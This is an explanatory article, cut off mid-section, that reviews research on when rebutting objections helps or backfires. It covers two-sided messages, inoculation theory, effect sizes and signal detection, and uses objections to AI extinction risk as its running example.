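# When rebutting objections to AI risk helps and when it backfires

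## What does it mean for a rebuttal to help or to backfire?

AI risk here means the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. Experts and the public disagree about how likely that is, so people who take the risk seriously often have to decide how to handle objections. Suppose an AI safety researcher sees a post that reads "AI has no desires, so it cannot be dangerous." She can answer it, ignore it and hope it does not spread, or address the point in her next talk, before her audience has seen the post. Psychologists and communication researchers have run many experiments on choices like hers, mostly about vaccines, politics or trivia and seldom about AI, but they do not all mean the same thing when they write that a message "worked" or "backfired".

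The post attacks an argument that goes roughly as follows. Companies will probably build AI systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful, and training may also produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended. Grace (2022) gives both reasons in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, where she outlines the argument before listing the gaps she sees in it. If a system's goals conflict with human interests and it is much more capable than people, they may be unable to stop it. The argument doesn't require the system to feel anything. In *Computers Don't Want*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2025) reviews one well-known version, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI has no wants of its own, but hold that we can reason about it as though it did.

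### Four kinds of objection

Some objections rest on a misconception about what the other side claims. The post about desires is an example if its author thinks the case for AI risk depends on machines having feelings.

Other objections are contested forecasts. One American wrote in a 2023 survey that "any such risk is years, decades, if not a century off," and nobody can yet prove that forecast wrong.

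Other disputes are about values or priorities. In *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2026) reconstruct what they call the Distraction Argument, that talk of extinction draws attention away from pressing current problems. Someone could think the risk is real and still make this objection.

Finally, some objections attack the speaker's motives. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, an online catalogue, includes the charges that companies play up the risk of catastrophe to attract investment and favorable regulation, and that alignment researchers do it to get funding.

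*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (Rethink Priorities, 2023) gives some idea of how common these objections are. The survey asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and about 31% disagreed. Of those, 36% wrote that other problems mattered more, 23.4% simply denied that AI would cause extinction, and 21.6% thought that AI was not a threat yet. Only 5% argued that AI was incapable of harm, typically because it has no sentience or emotions. The question's comparison of AI with nuclear war probably inflated the share who mentioned priorities, and opinion may have changed since 2023. Still, the researcher's post represents a minority of the objections she is likely to meet.

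Different kinds of objection may call for different answers. If a reader has misunderstood the claim, stating it clearly may be enough. A disagreement about a forecast calls for evidence and an honest account of the uncertainty. Facts about machines can't settle by themselves how much attention extinction deserves compared with surveillance or climate change, so an answer to that objection has to engage with what the objector cares about. An accusation about the speaker's motives could be true without refuting the argument, though it does give people a reason to discount the speaker's word and look for independent evidence.

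Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort scepticism by "the type of mistaken thinking involved". This assumes that sceptics are mistaken and makes it hard to distinguish them from deniers.

The same sentence can also express different kinds of objection. Fortnow writes that a machine "does not have wants or desires", which sounds just like the post, but he has read the book and knows what it claims. He rejects the step from "we can reason about AI as though it had preferences" to predictions about what it will do. He argues that goal-oriented behaviour is a property of the system's training, not evidence of independent agency, and he worries more about how humans will use AI. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, objects instead that a system must be able to tell whether each sub-goal is done to carry out a plan, and that language models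 cannot tell true from false. That is a claim about capability, which anyone can test against current systems. Explaining that nobody thinks machines have feelings would not answer either writer's objection.

### The types of message

The researcher has several ways to write her answer, and experimenters have separate names for them. The table applies each to the post.

| Type of message | Definition | Example |
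|---|---|---|
| One-sided message | Gives only the arguments for its own conclusion | "A capable AI system with the wrong goal could do enormous damage." |
| Two-sided message, non-refutational | Mentions an opposing argument and leaves it unanswered | "Some people doubt the danger because AI has no desires. Others worry that a capable system could have the wrong goal." |
| Two-sided message, refutational (a rebuttal) | States the objection and gives reasons against it | "Some people think that AI is safe because it has no desires. But a chess program has no desires either, and it still beats you." |
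| Prebunking, or inoculation | Warns people of an argument and answers a weakened form of it before they meet it from its proponents | "You may soon hear that AI is harmless because it wants nothing. Remember the chess program, which wants nothing and wins." |
| Correction | Comes after or alongside a false claim and says that the claim is false | "'AI has no desires, so it cannot be dangerous.' This is false. A system can cause harm without wanting to." |
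| Refutation text | A teaching text that states a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains the correct account | "Many people believe that a machine must want to hurt us before it can. This is a misconception. Training shapes a system to reach certain results, and it may reach them by harmful routes whether or not it feels anything." |

The categories overlap. Prebunking and correction can use nearly the same words and differ mainly in timing. Prebunking also includes a warning. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), describes inoculation as warning people that a belief will be attacked and refuting the attack in advance. It distinguishes inoculation against a particular claim from inoculation against a technique used in many claims, such as a logical fallacy. The correction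 in the table follows the layout used in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022), where participants read the claim again, followed by "This is false" and two or three sentences of explanation with a reputable source.

Corrections and refutation texts only make sense if the claim is false. "No desires, therefore no danger" is false, since many dangerous things have no desires, but nobody has shown that Fortnow's argument is. Campaigners do not always distinguish false claims from unrefuted ones. PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* answers the forecast that human-level AI is still far away partly by asserting that continued progress makes powerful AI "inevitable at some point". This presents a competing forecast as a correction.

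### Four outcomes

Suppose the researcher posts her rebuttal. It helps if readers end up believing the objection less than they would have without the rebuttal, even if the effect is partial or temporary. *Searching for the Backfire Effect* (Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, 2020) describes people who keep using a false claim in their reasoning after a credible correction, and people who change their minds and then drift back. The paper counts neither as backfire, because belief did move in the intended direction.

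A rebuttal has no effect if people believe the objection as much as they would have without it, and it backfires if they believe the objection more. One proposed reason for backfiring is that a rebuttal repeats the objection, and people tend to believe what sounds familiar. A rebuttal amplifies the objection if it introduces it to people who would not otherwise have heard it.

Backfire depends on what people believe after the rebuttal, and is easy to confuse with amplification, which depends only on who hears the objection. If forty people saw the original post and the researcher quotes it to forty thousand followers, she has amplified it, whatever the followers conclude. They may well be unpersuaded by the objection, in which case reaching them has done little harm. If she instead replies to the author in private, she amplifies nothing, but the reply backfires if the author digs in, as he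 or she may.

Some researchers use "backfire" more loosely. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (2026) applies the word to several side effects of short training videos, including a poorer ability to recognise content that was not manipulative. That effect is harmful, but it differs from strengthening the belief under attack.

A rebuttal helps, in the sense that ought to matter, if it leaves people with a more accurate idea of what each side claims and how good the evidence is. None of the four outcomes measures this. The first three concern only which way belief moves, and amplification concerns only who hears the objection. If Fortnow is right about agency, a rebuttal that talks his readers out of his view has changed their beliefs as intended but left them worse off. Conversely, a reader might start with the crude version of the objection, learn what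 the case for AI risk claims, and end up holding Fortnow's version more firmly than they held the crude one. A belief scale would record a backfire, even though the reader understands the dispute better. Experimenters can measure gains in accuracy directly when the claim is plainly false, but with an open question they have to measure understanding separately from agreement.

### Without the rebuttal, compared with what?

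Nobody can observe the same readers both with and without the rebuttal, so experimenters have to estimate what readers would have thought without it. They can question people before and after, compare them with a group that saw only the objection, or compare them with a no-exposure baseline, a group that saw neither the objection nor the rebuttal.

This choice can determine whether we conclude that a rebuttal helped or backfired. Here are some invented scores for belief in the objection, from 0 (certainly wrong) to 10 (certainly right). The two surveys are a month apart, and newspapers report a serious AI accident between them.

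| Group | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| No exposure | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Objection alone | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Objection, then rebuttal | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The rebuttal group's agreement with the objection is the same before and after, which suggests the rebuttal did nothing. But its agreement is a point lower than that of the group that saw only the objection, which suggests the rebuttal worked. It is also a point higher than that of the no-exposure group, because the accident made people who hadn't seen the exchange doubt the objection. By that comparison, the exchange looks like a failure.

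The right comparison depends on the reader. People who had already seen the post would otherwise have been left with the objection alone, and for them the researcher did well to reply. But for followers who would never have come across the post, the alternative was no exposure at all, and she might have done better not to reply. Those followers would see her rebuttal without the objection, so a careful experiment needs a fourth group that gets only the rebuttal.

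Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*, ran that four-group design with false claims that hardly anyone had heard. In their second experiment, they measured how far people's reasoning agreed with the claims a week later, on a scale from 0 to 10. The no-exposure group averaged 5.01, people who had seen only the claims 5.51, and people who had seen the claims and then the corrections 4.98. The corrections therefore undid the effect of the claims, but left people about where they would have been had they seen neither. A group tested about a minute after reading both claims and corrections averaged 3.49, well below the no-exposure average. Many studies compare corrections only with the claim alone, a limitation that *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) also points out.

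Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. If a survey question is noisy, people who give a very low answer the first time will tend to give a higher one the second time, even if they saw no message in between. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer use simulated data to show how this can look like a backfire among people who barely believed the claim to begin with. Researchers can account for this by also surveying a comparison group twice, without showing it the rebuttal, and measuring how much its answers change.

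### Effect sizes and intervals

A one-point gap on a ten-point scale can be large or small, depending on how much people's scores vary. Researchers therefore divide the gap between two group averages by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. The result is an effect size, usually written *g* or *d* (the two differ by a small adjustment for sample size).

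The table shows a one-point gap between "objection alone" and "objection, then rebuttal". If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, *g* is 1.0 / 2.5 = 0.4. If we flip the scale so that higher scores mean less belief in the objection, and assume that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a *g* of 0.4 puts about 66% of the rebuttal group above the median of the comparison group. A rebuttal with no effect would put 50% there. Lipsey and colleagues (2012), in *Translating the Statistical Representation of the Effects of Education Interventions*, recommend this kind of translation but warn that the same raw gap gives a larger effect size in a more uniform sample. For example, if AI researchers' scores had a standard deviation of only 1.25 points, a one-point gap would be a *g* of 0.8.

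Persuasion researchers often report a correlation, *r*, instead. With two groups of equal size, an *r* of 0.1 is equivalent to a *g* of about 0.2, and an *r* of about 0.2 to a *g* of 0.4. A *g* of 0.2 puts 58% of the treated group above the comparison group's median. Textbooks call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these labels arbitrary and notes that an effect of 0.1 on suicide rates would matter a lot.

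A meta-analysis, which pools many studies, reports an average effect with a confidence interval around it. That is the range in which the *average* plausibly lies, and it narrows as studies accumulate. The researcher has a different question, namely what will happen when she tries this once, on her own audience. For that she needs a prediction interval, the range in which the effect of the next similar study is expected to fall. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, calculate it as

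average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the uncertainty about the average, τ is the amount by which true effects differ from study to study, and *t* is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. More studies shrink SE. They do not shrink τ, so if a technique really does help in some settings and hurt in others, the prediction interval stays wide however much data there is.

The two intervals can give very different impressions. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of choices that persuaders face, such as whether to tell a story. Across 34 studies, stories persuaded slightly better, with an average *r* of 0.067 and a confidence interval from 0.028 to 0.105. But the prediction interval ran from −0.107 to 0.237. On the assumptions behind that interval, about one comparable study in five should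 find that the story does worse. Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included both positive and negative values.

O'Keefe and Hoeken stress that these effect sizes compare one form of message with another. Two rebuttals can both persuade well and still differ by close to zero. A tiny *r* in such a study may mean that a researcher needn't worry much about how to phrase her reply, but it can't show whether she should reply at all, because every group in the comparison received a message.

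## Is it better to raise an objection and answer it, or to leave it out?

Suppose the AI safety researcher is deciding whether to raise the objection that AI has no desires in her talk. If she leaves it out, listeners who already believe it may repeat it to themselves as she speaks, but raising it may introduce it to people who had never thought of it. The producers of the US Army's orientation programmes argued over the same choice during the Second World War, and the psychologists Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield ran an experiment on it. They published the results in *Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949), and Schramm (1960) reprinted their account in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

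### Two radio programmes about the Pacific war

In early 1945 the Army worried that soldiers expected the war to end soon. It wanted them to believe that Japan would hold out for at least two years after Germany's surrender. The one-sided programme presented this case in fifteen minutes, citing the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the large army that American troops had not yet fought, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided programme repeated all of it and added four minutes of opposing points, including American naval victories, Japan's shipping losses and the damage that bombing would do. The commentator acknowledged these advantages but argued that the war would be long in spite of them.

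Eight training companies estimated the length of the war in a questionnaire in the first week of April. A week later, one randomly chosen platoon from each company heard the one-sided programme, another heard the two-sided programme, and a third heard neither. The men then estimated the length of the war again, believing that the Army wanted their opinion of its orientation meetings, and 625 men answered both times. To measure each programme's effect, Hovland and colleagues subtracted the percentage of men who had shortened their estimate from the percentage who had lengthened it by half a year or more. They then subtracted the same figure for the men who had heard neither programme.

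The two programmes did almost equally well over the whole audience, but different men responded to each. The table shows the net percentage of men who moved to a longer estimate.

| Listeners | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected less than two years | 36% | 48% |
| Had expected two years or more | 52% | 23% |
| Had not finished high school | 46% | 31% |
| Had finished high school | 35% | 49% |

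When Hovland and colleagues split the men by both opinion and schooling, the two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups. The exception was men who had not finished high school and already expected a long war. The one-sided programme moved a net 64% of them, compared with −3% for the two-sided programme. Cohen (1964) concluded from this in *The Communication* that a communicator needs to know the audience's education and existing beliefs before choosing between the two approaches.

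That is a lot to conclude from one small group. Only about a quarter of the men had expected a long war, and roughly half of those had not finished high school, so each of the two figures probably comes from fewer than thirty men. Hovland and colleagues put the probability of such a gap arising by chance at less than one in a hundred. But they assigned whole platoons to the programmes, and men in a platoon influence one another, so the true probability is higher. They also tested only one pair of programmes. A summary of their book, published by the Social Science Research Council in June 1949, includes their warning that anyone comparing two media needs a sizeable sample of products from each, just as they need a sample of people. The same warning applies to comparing one-sided and two-sided messages.

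Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three months after Germany, so the men who had expected a short war were right. The two-sided programme was better than the other at changing their minds, which counted as success in the experiment.

### Answered and unanswered objections

Early researchers called a message "two-sided" whether or not it answered the objections it raised. Mike Allen separated the two kinds in 1991, in *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages*. Refutational two-sided messages persuaded best, one-sided messages came next, and non-refutational two-sided messages did worst. Allen also tested whether the audience's prior view determined which message worked better, as it seemed to in the Army, but the pooled results did not support this. *Testing a model of message sidedness* reports new experiments that compared all three types directly.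 The order was the same across 17 messages, which partly addresses the worry about relying on a single pair of messages.

Daniel O'Keefe's 1999 meta-analysis was larger, with 107 studies and 20,111 participants. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) gives its average effects. In 42 studies, messages that refuted opposing arguments were more persuasive than one-sided messages (average *r* = 0.08). In the other 65, messages that mentioned opposing arguments without refuting them were less persuasive than one-sided messages (average *r* = −0.05). In an AI Impacts survey, unanswered counterarguments likewise lowered respondents' concern about AI risk.

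These differences are small. With an *r* of 0.08, about 56% of the people who read the rebuttal would be more persuaded than the median reader of the one-sided message. With an *r* of −0.05, the figure is about 46%. The differences also cancel out in the overall average, which was −0.002 when O'Keefe and Hoeken pooled all 107 studies. Someone who looked only at that average would conclude that two-sided messages are no more persuasive than one-sided ones.

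The researcher should do slightly better if she raises the objection about desires and answers it with her chess example than if she omits it, but slightly worse if she raises it and leaves it unanswered. The likely effect is less clear when she can't refute an objection. The Army's commentator granted that the American navy was superior and argued that the war would still be long. Similarly, she could grant that human-level AI may be decades away and argue that preparing for it could take decades too. Such a reply concedes the fact but disputes the conclusion drawn from it, so it has something in common with both kinds of two-sided message. The average effects of the two kinds have opposite signs, and she can't tell from them which kind her reply would resemble.

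### Does the answer work by earning trust?

One explanation for the advantage of rebuttals is that listeners trust a speaker who brings up the other side unprompted and discount one who seems to be hiding it. Another is that many listeners already have an objection but no answer to it, and the rebuttal supplies one. Listeners who had never thought of the objection don't need the answer, but if the speaker raises the objection without answering it, they leave with a new reason for doubt.

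Raising an objection without answering it makes a speaker less persuasive on average, so credibility can't be the only reason that answering objections helps. If it were, unanswered objections should help too, because a speaker who admits a difficulty and has no reply looks at least as candid as one who has a reply ready. Any trust the speaker earns by admitting the difficulty must be too small to make up for the doubt it raises.

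The wartime experiment also fits poorly with the credibility explanation. Of the men who heard the one-sided programme, 61% said that it did a good job of giving the facts, against 54% for the two-sided one. Hovland and colleagues attributed this to both programmes' failure to mention that Russia might join the war against Japan. Less than a week earlier, the Russians had announced that they would not renew their non-aggression pact with Japan. When asked what was missing, 23% of the two-sided audience wrote in Russian help, compared with 13% of the one-sided audience. In a trial in March, when Russia was less in the news, soldiers had rated the two-sided version as more complete.

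The men most likely to notice the gap were those who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Russian help. Among them, only 37% thought the two-sided programme did a good job of giving the facts, against 53% for the one-sided programme. Hovland and colleagues concluded that a message which sets out to cover both sides must include every important argument against it, or it "may 'boomerang'". But their data on opinions show no boomerang in this group, where 43% of those who heard the two-sided programme moved to a longer estimate, against 36% of those who heard the one-sided programme. That 7-point lead was smaller than the 16-point lead among men who weren't counting on Russia. Credibility doesn't easily explain why the two-sided programme persuaded more of these men even though they rated its coverage lower, but with around 70 men hearing each programme, the 7 points could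 be chance.

Credibility also depends on the audience noticing that a message is balanced. In the genetic testing experiment in *How message appeals and prior product use influence information processing, risk perceptions*, people rated two-sided messages 5.09 for two-sidedness and one-sided messages 4.30. Their ratings of how one-sided the messages were differed even less (4.31 for two-sided messages and 4.75 for one-sided ones), and that difference could be due to chance. Many readers apparently don't notice an omission unless they already know what is missing.

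Whether the audience already knows an objection therefore matters to both explanations. Cohen describes work from 1955 by Thistlethwaite and Kamenetzky, who found that including opposing facts reduced attitude change when the audience had not known them. Leaving out well-known opposing facts also weakened the message. The first result makes sense if a message can introduce doubts as well as answer them. The second fits either explanation, because a listener who knows the missing fact may distrust the speaker or may still have the doubt.

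An experiment could separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the speaker's credibility by having somebody else give the answer. If a researcher presents a one-sided case and a second speaker then raises and answers the objection about desires, listeners hear the answer but have no reason to think the researcher more candid. If the rebuttal still has an advantage over leaving the objection out, that advantage doesn't depend on her credibility. Experimenters could also test whether listeners who hear her rebut the objection herself are more likely to believe her on an unrelated matter, such as how much electricity data centres use. Greater trust in her should carry over to that subject, whereas the answer about desires should have no bearing on it.

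Both explanations favour answering objections that the audience already knows, but they differ over obscure ones. According to one, a speaker who raises an objection that nobody in the room had heard of may gain some trust, but according to the other, she has given the audience a new doubt that she then has to remove.

### What to expect from a single talk

Effects vary widely around all these averages. For two-sided against one-sided messages, O'Keefe and Hoeken give a confidence interval for the average effect of −0.035 to 0.030, and a prediction interval for the effect in a new study of −0.277 to 0.273. About 71% of the two-sided audience would end up above the median of the one-sided audience at the top of the prediction interval, and about 28% at the bottom.

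Part of that spread exists because the row mixes answered with unanswered objections, but only a small part. The prediction interval implies that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation, τ, of about 0.138. The two kinds of message make up 39% and 61% of the studies and their averages differ by 0.13, so the variation that remains within each kind is roughly

√(0.138² − 0.39 × 0.61 × 0.13²) ≈ 0.12

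If both kinds vary equally, the prediction interval for rebuttals alone runs from about −0.17 to 0.33. On those assumptions, a rebuttal would beat a one-sided message in about three comparable cases out of four, and an unanswered objection would do so in about one out of three. The researcher has reasonable grounds for preferring a rebuttal, but it could do worse than a one-sided message in her particular case.

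Perhaps researchers could narrow this range by specifying the circumstances. In advertising, Crowley and Hoyer (1994) tried to explain inconsistent findings with factors such as how much negative information an advertisement includes, where that information appears, and how important the admitted flaw is. But O'Keefe and Hoeken's findings suggest that this approach may not help much. They examined 93 averages for particular kinds of message or audience, across many design choices, and 90 of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values.

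Their table also allows a comparison between rebuttals and other uses of a speaker's time. Across the 30 design choices and 1,149 studies, the median average effect was an *r* of 0.10, so the 0.08 for rebuttals is ordinary. Giving more evidence had an average effect of 0.225, and even its prediction interval, from 0.040 to 0.395, was above zero. Stronger arguments averaged 0.190. The Army added its four minutes on the other side without cutting anything from the programme, but a speaker with a fixed slot has to cut something. If she cuts evidence to raise and answer an objection that few of her listeners hold, her talk will probably be less persuasive.

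### Listeners who disagree

Recent experiments have looked at trust and openness as well as persuasion, and in these the listener's prior view does seem to matter. In *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, Xu and Petty (2021) gave people messages that opposed their views. The more a person's view rested on moral conviction, the more a two-sided message increased their openness to the contrary view, compared with a one-sided message. This held for both a divisive issue and one on which most people agree. Their *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (2024), which covers three further studies with 963 participants, extended the result to less moral topics on which people held strong views, measured, for example, by their certainty.

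Someone who thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present injustices may well hold that view on moral grounds. Xu and Petty's results suggest that such a person would be more open to a researcher who acknowledged the case for working on present harms. Xu and Petty emphasise openness, though, and a more open listener may still disagree.

Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, measured trust and agreement separately. They rewrote persuasive official British texts to give both benefits and risks, state the uncertainties and the quality of the evidence, and correct likely misunderstandings in advance. Their first study, in April 2021, compared the persuasive and balanced versions of a text on COVID-19 vaccines among 1,959 unvaccinated adults. On average, readers trusted both versions equally. But people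 who doubted the vaccines trusted the balanced version more, and it made them less angry and less inclined to argue back in their heads. Only the readers most enthusiastic about the vaccines, about 14% of the sample, trusted the persuasive version slightly more. Intentions to get vaccinated did not differ between the two versions.

The second study asked 1,034 adults about building a new nuclear power station. Readers rated the balanced text as more trustworthy than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70 on a seven-point scale), and again the difference was greatest among those who already disliked nuclear power. Yet the persuasive text left people more supportive of the power station, whatever they had thought beforehand. People who disagree may trust a balanced speaker more without being any more persuaded, which may explain why Allen found no sign that prior views determine which message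 persuades, while Xu and Petty found that prior views matter for openness.

Kerr and colleagues changed several things at once, so they can't tell which change earned readers' trust. They also had no control group that read neither text, so they can't tell whether the persuasive text raised support for the power station or the balanced one lowered it by telling people about real drawbacks. If the balanced text lowered support that way, some readers changed their minds for good reasons.

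*Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* argues that honest argument and effective persuasion need not conflict, because speakers who face objections and refute them persuade slightly better than those who avoid them. That is encouraging for a speaker who has a good refutation. When a sceptic offers a forecast that the researcher can't refute, however, her position is closer to the one in the nuclear study. If she admits that she can't refute it, the sceptics in the audience may trust her more, but the audience as a whole may still end up less convinced than after a one-sided talk.

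## Does answering an objection in advance protect people from it?

Experiments on two-sided messages mostly measure what people believe soon after the message. But a week later, the researcher's listeners may hear the objection about desires from somebody who believes it and argues for it well. If she has already answered it, they may be harder to persuade. The psychologist William McGuire developed this idea into inoculation theory in the early 1960s. The name comes from vaccines, which expose the body to a weakened virus so that it can fight off a stronger one.

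McGuire thought that people protect many of their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. Someone who has only heard that brushing your teeth is good for you will be very sure of it but will never have had to defend it, so a strong attack may succeed. Giving them more reasons to brush won't help much, because they think the matter is obvious and pay little attention. A weakened counterargument shows them that the belief can be attacked. Researchers call this awareness "threat" and the rebuttal that follows "refutational preemption". The rebuttal should protect them against that counterargument. If the threat also prompts them to look for ways to defend the belief, they should be better protected against arguments they haven't heard.

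### Four health beliefs under attack

McGuire tested this on 168 University of Illinois students in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961). He chose four "truisms", health beliefs that hardly any student doubted, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. The students thought they were trying out a test of analytical ability. They read passages of about 600 words and underlined each paragraph's main point.

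Some passages supported a belief with two arguments. Others mentioned two arguments against it, for example that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and refuted them in detail. An attack then presented two arguments against the belief at full strength, either the ones the student had just seen refuted or two new ones. Finally, the students rated each belief on a scale from 1 to 15. The table shows the averages.

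| Read before the attack | No attack | Attack with the refuted arguments | Attack with new arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Support only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Refutation only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Support and refutation | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Without a defence, the attack lowered students' belief by 2.5 points. Refuting the same arguments beforehand prevented nearly all of that loss but did not protect against new arguments. Students who read both support for the belief and a refutation lost less than half as much as those with no defence, whichever arguments the attack used.

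The result for new arguments contradicted two earlier studies, in which a refutation had protected people against arguments it didn't mention. Those studies left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas this one took place within two hours. McGuire suggested that people need time to find reasons for a belief they have never had to defend, and that a supportive passage gives them those reasons immediately. The researcher's chess example might therefore prepare her listeners for "AI has no desires" but not for Fortnow's argument about agency, especially if they hear it the same afternoon. She would do better to also include her positive reasons for concern.

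McGuire also gave some students the refutation after the attack. When the refutation and the attack covered the same arguments, these students ended up at 12.31, compared with 12.16 for those who had read the refutation first. Across the whole experiment, the order made a negligible difference. Later research on fake news is mixed. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, cite one study in which corrections worked better than prebunking and another in which they worked worse. The case for answering early may be mainly practical, since the researcher has her listeners' attention now and may not have it after they encounter the objection.

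Answering an objection early may also lower belief. Students who read a refutation and then met no attack had an average belief score of 11.30, below the 12.44 of those who read nothing. The gap was not statistically significant, and chance probably exaggerates it. Some of the averages rest on only 24 ratings, and students who read an attack after the refutation averaged 12.16, when it would be odd for an attack to raise belief. Still, this is the relevant comparison for listeners who would otherwise never have come across the objection.

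### Repeating the experiment

*Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the first inoculation experiment, published by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, with 679 Dutch students. It tested two truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics and the importance of investing in education. The students read refutations, supportive essays or nothing, rated their beliefs, and read a strong attack two to seven days later. Belief fell by 1.40 points among those who had read refutations, 2.40 among those who had read supportive essays, and 2.22 among those who had read nothing.

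The benefit is a little smaller if we compare final belief scores instead of how far belief fell. After the attack, the inoculated students averaged 11.51 and the students who had read nothing averaged 10.91. This gap is 0.60 rather than 0.82 because the inoculated students started slightly lower, at 12.91 against 13.13. It corresponds to a *g* of about 0.28, which would put 61% of the inoculated students above the median of the others. For antibiotics alone, the difference in how far belief fell could easily have been due to chance.

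Fransen and colleagues also dropped 188 students who rated either belief below 10 in the first session. Most of the students had already read an essay before giving those ratings. If the refutations lowered some students' ratings below 10, those students are missing from the results, and the 0.60 is too favourable to inoculation.

John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled the inoculation experiments in a 2010 meta-analysis. The averages that Fransen and colleagues quote from it amount to a *d* of about 0.42 for inoculation compared with no message, and about 0.22 compared with a supportive message. The meta-analysis excludes McGuire's own experiments because he reported too few statistics.

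Banas and Rains found that inoculation protected people equally well against arguments it had refuted and arguments it hadn't mentioned, which supports McGuire's theory better than his 1961 experiment did. But they found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, although in McGuire's theory threat is what motivates people to look for defences. The evidence that inoculation works is therefore stronger than the evidence for McGuire's explanation of how it works.

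These findings concern people who already hold the belief. McGuire doubted that his results would carry over to controversial subjects, where people know that others disagree. He expected people to make more use of supportive arguments on those subjects, and perhaps to avoid refutations that remind them of strong objections. Truisms can also lose that status, and in a pilot test by Fransen and colleagues, none of McGuire's original statements reached the average score of 13 that they required of a truism. Few audiences regard the danger from AI as a truism, so the researcher can expect less protection than the average effects suggest. If a listener already thinks that AI is safe because it has no desires, the researcher has to correct that belief rather than protect an existing one.

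Inoculation can also protect beliefs that are wrong. One of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to detect tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend for healthy people. Students he successfully inoculated were better able to resist arguments that turned out to have some merit, so the experiment doesn't show whether it is legitimate to rebut an objection in advance when it may be correct.

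### Arguments and manipulation techniques

Much of the recent research on prebunking deals with manipulation techniques instead of specific arguments. In *Bad News*, an online game, players spend about 15 minutes as a producer of fake news, gathering followers with six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute game about COVID-19 that covers three techniques. Both games are meant to help players recognise these techniques in news they haven't seen before, whatever its subject.

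Fransen and colleagues point out that games teaching people to recognise manipulation differ from McGuire's refutations, which dealt with a particular topic and were meant to strengthen a belief about it. Someone may recognise that an item is manipulative and still be influenced by what it claims.

Answering "AI has no desires, so it cannot be dangerous" in advance is the kind of prebunking McGuire studied. The objection contains a bad inference but no emotional language or fake expert, so teaching people to spot those techniques would give them no reason to question it. Technique training is more useful against attacks on motives, though people might apply the lesson too broadly and stop asking who pays for research, which is often a sensible question.

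In *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches across existing studies and reported that messages about content did more to raise credibility and people's intention to share. The games and videos are therefore only indirect evidence about the researcher's talk. But they have led psychologists to examine whether prebunking makes people better judges of what they read or just more suspicious of everything. McGuire's design could not distinguish between these effects, because he measured only whether people still agreed with a belief.

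### How to tell judgement from suspicion

Suppose people read sound and misleading posts about AI and flag the ones they consider misleading. Before a prebunking lesson, they flag 50% of the misleading posts and 20% of the sound ones. Afterward, they flag 70% of the misleading posts. Whether they have learned anything useful depends on how many of the sound posts they now flag.

| | Misleading posts flagged | Sound posts flagged | *d′* |
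|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 50% | 20% | 0.84 |
| After, if people are more suspicious | 70% | 38% | 0.83 |
| After, if people discriminate better | 70% | 20% | 1.37 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each post seems misleading to the reader to some degree. Sound posts form a bell curve along that scale, and misleading posts form another, centred higher. The reader flags every post above a certain threshold. Discrimination, or *d′* ("d prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations.

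Before the lesson, 20% of the sound posts lay beyond the threshold, so the threshold was 0.84 standard deviations above the centre of their curve. Half of the misleading posts lay beyond the threshold, so it was at the centre of their curve. The two centres were therefore 0.84 standard deviations apart.

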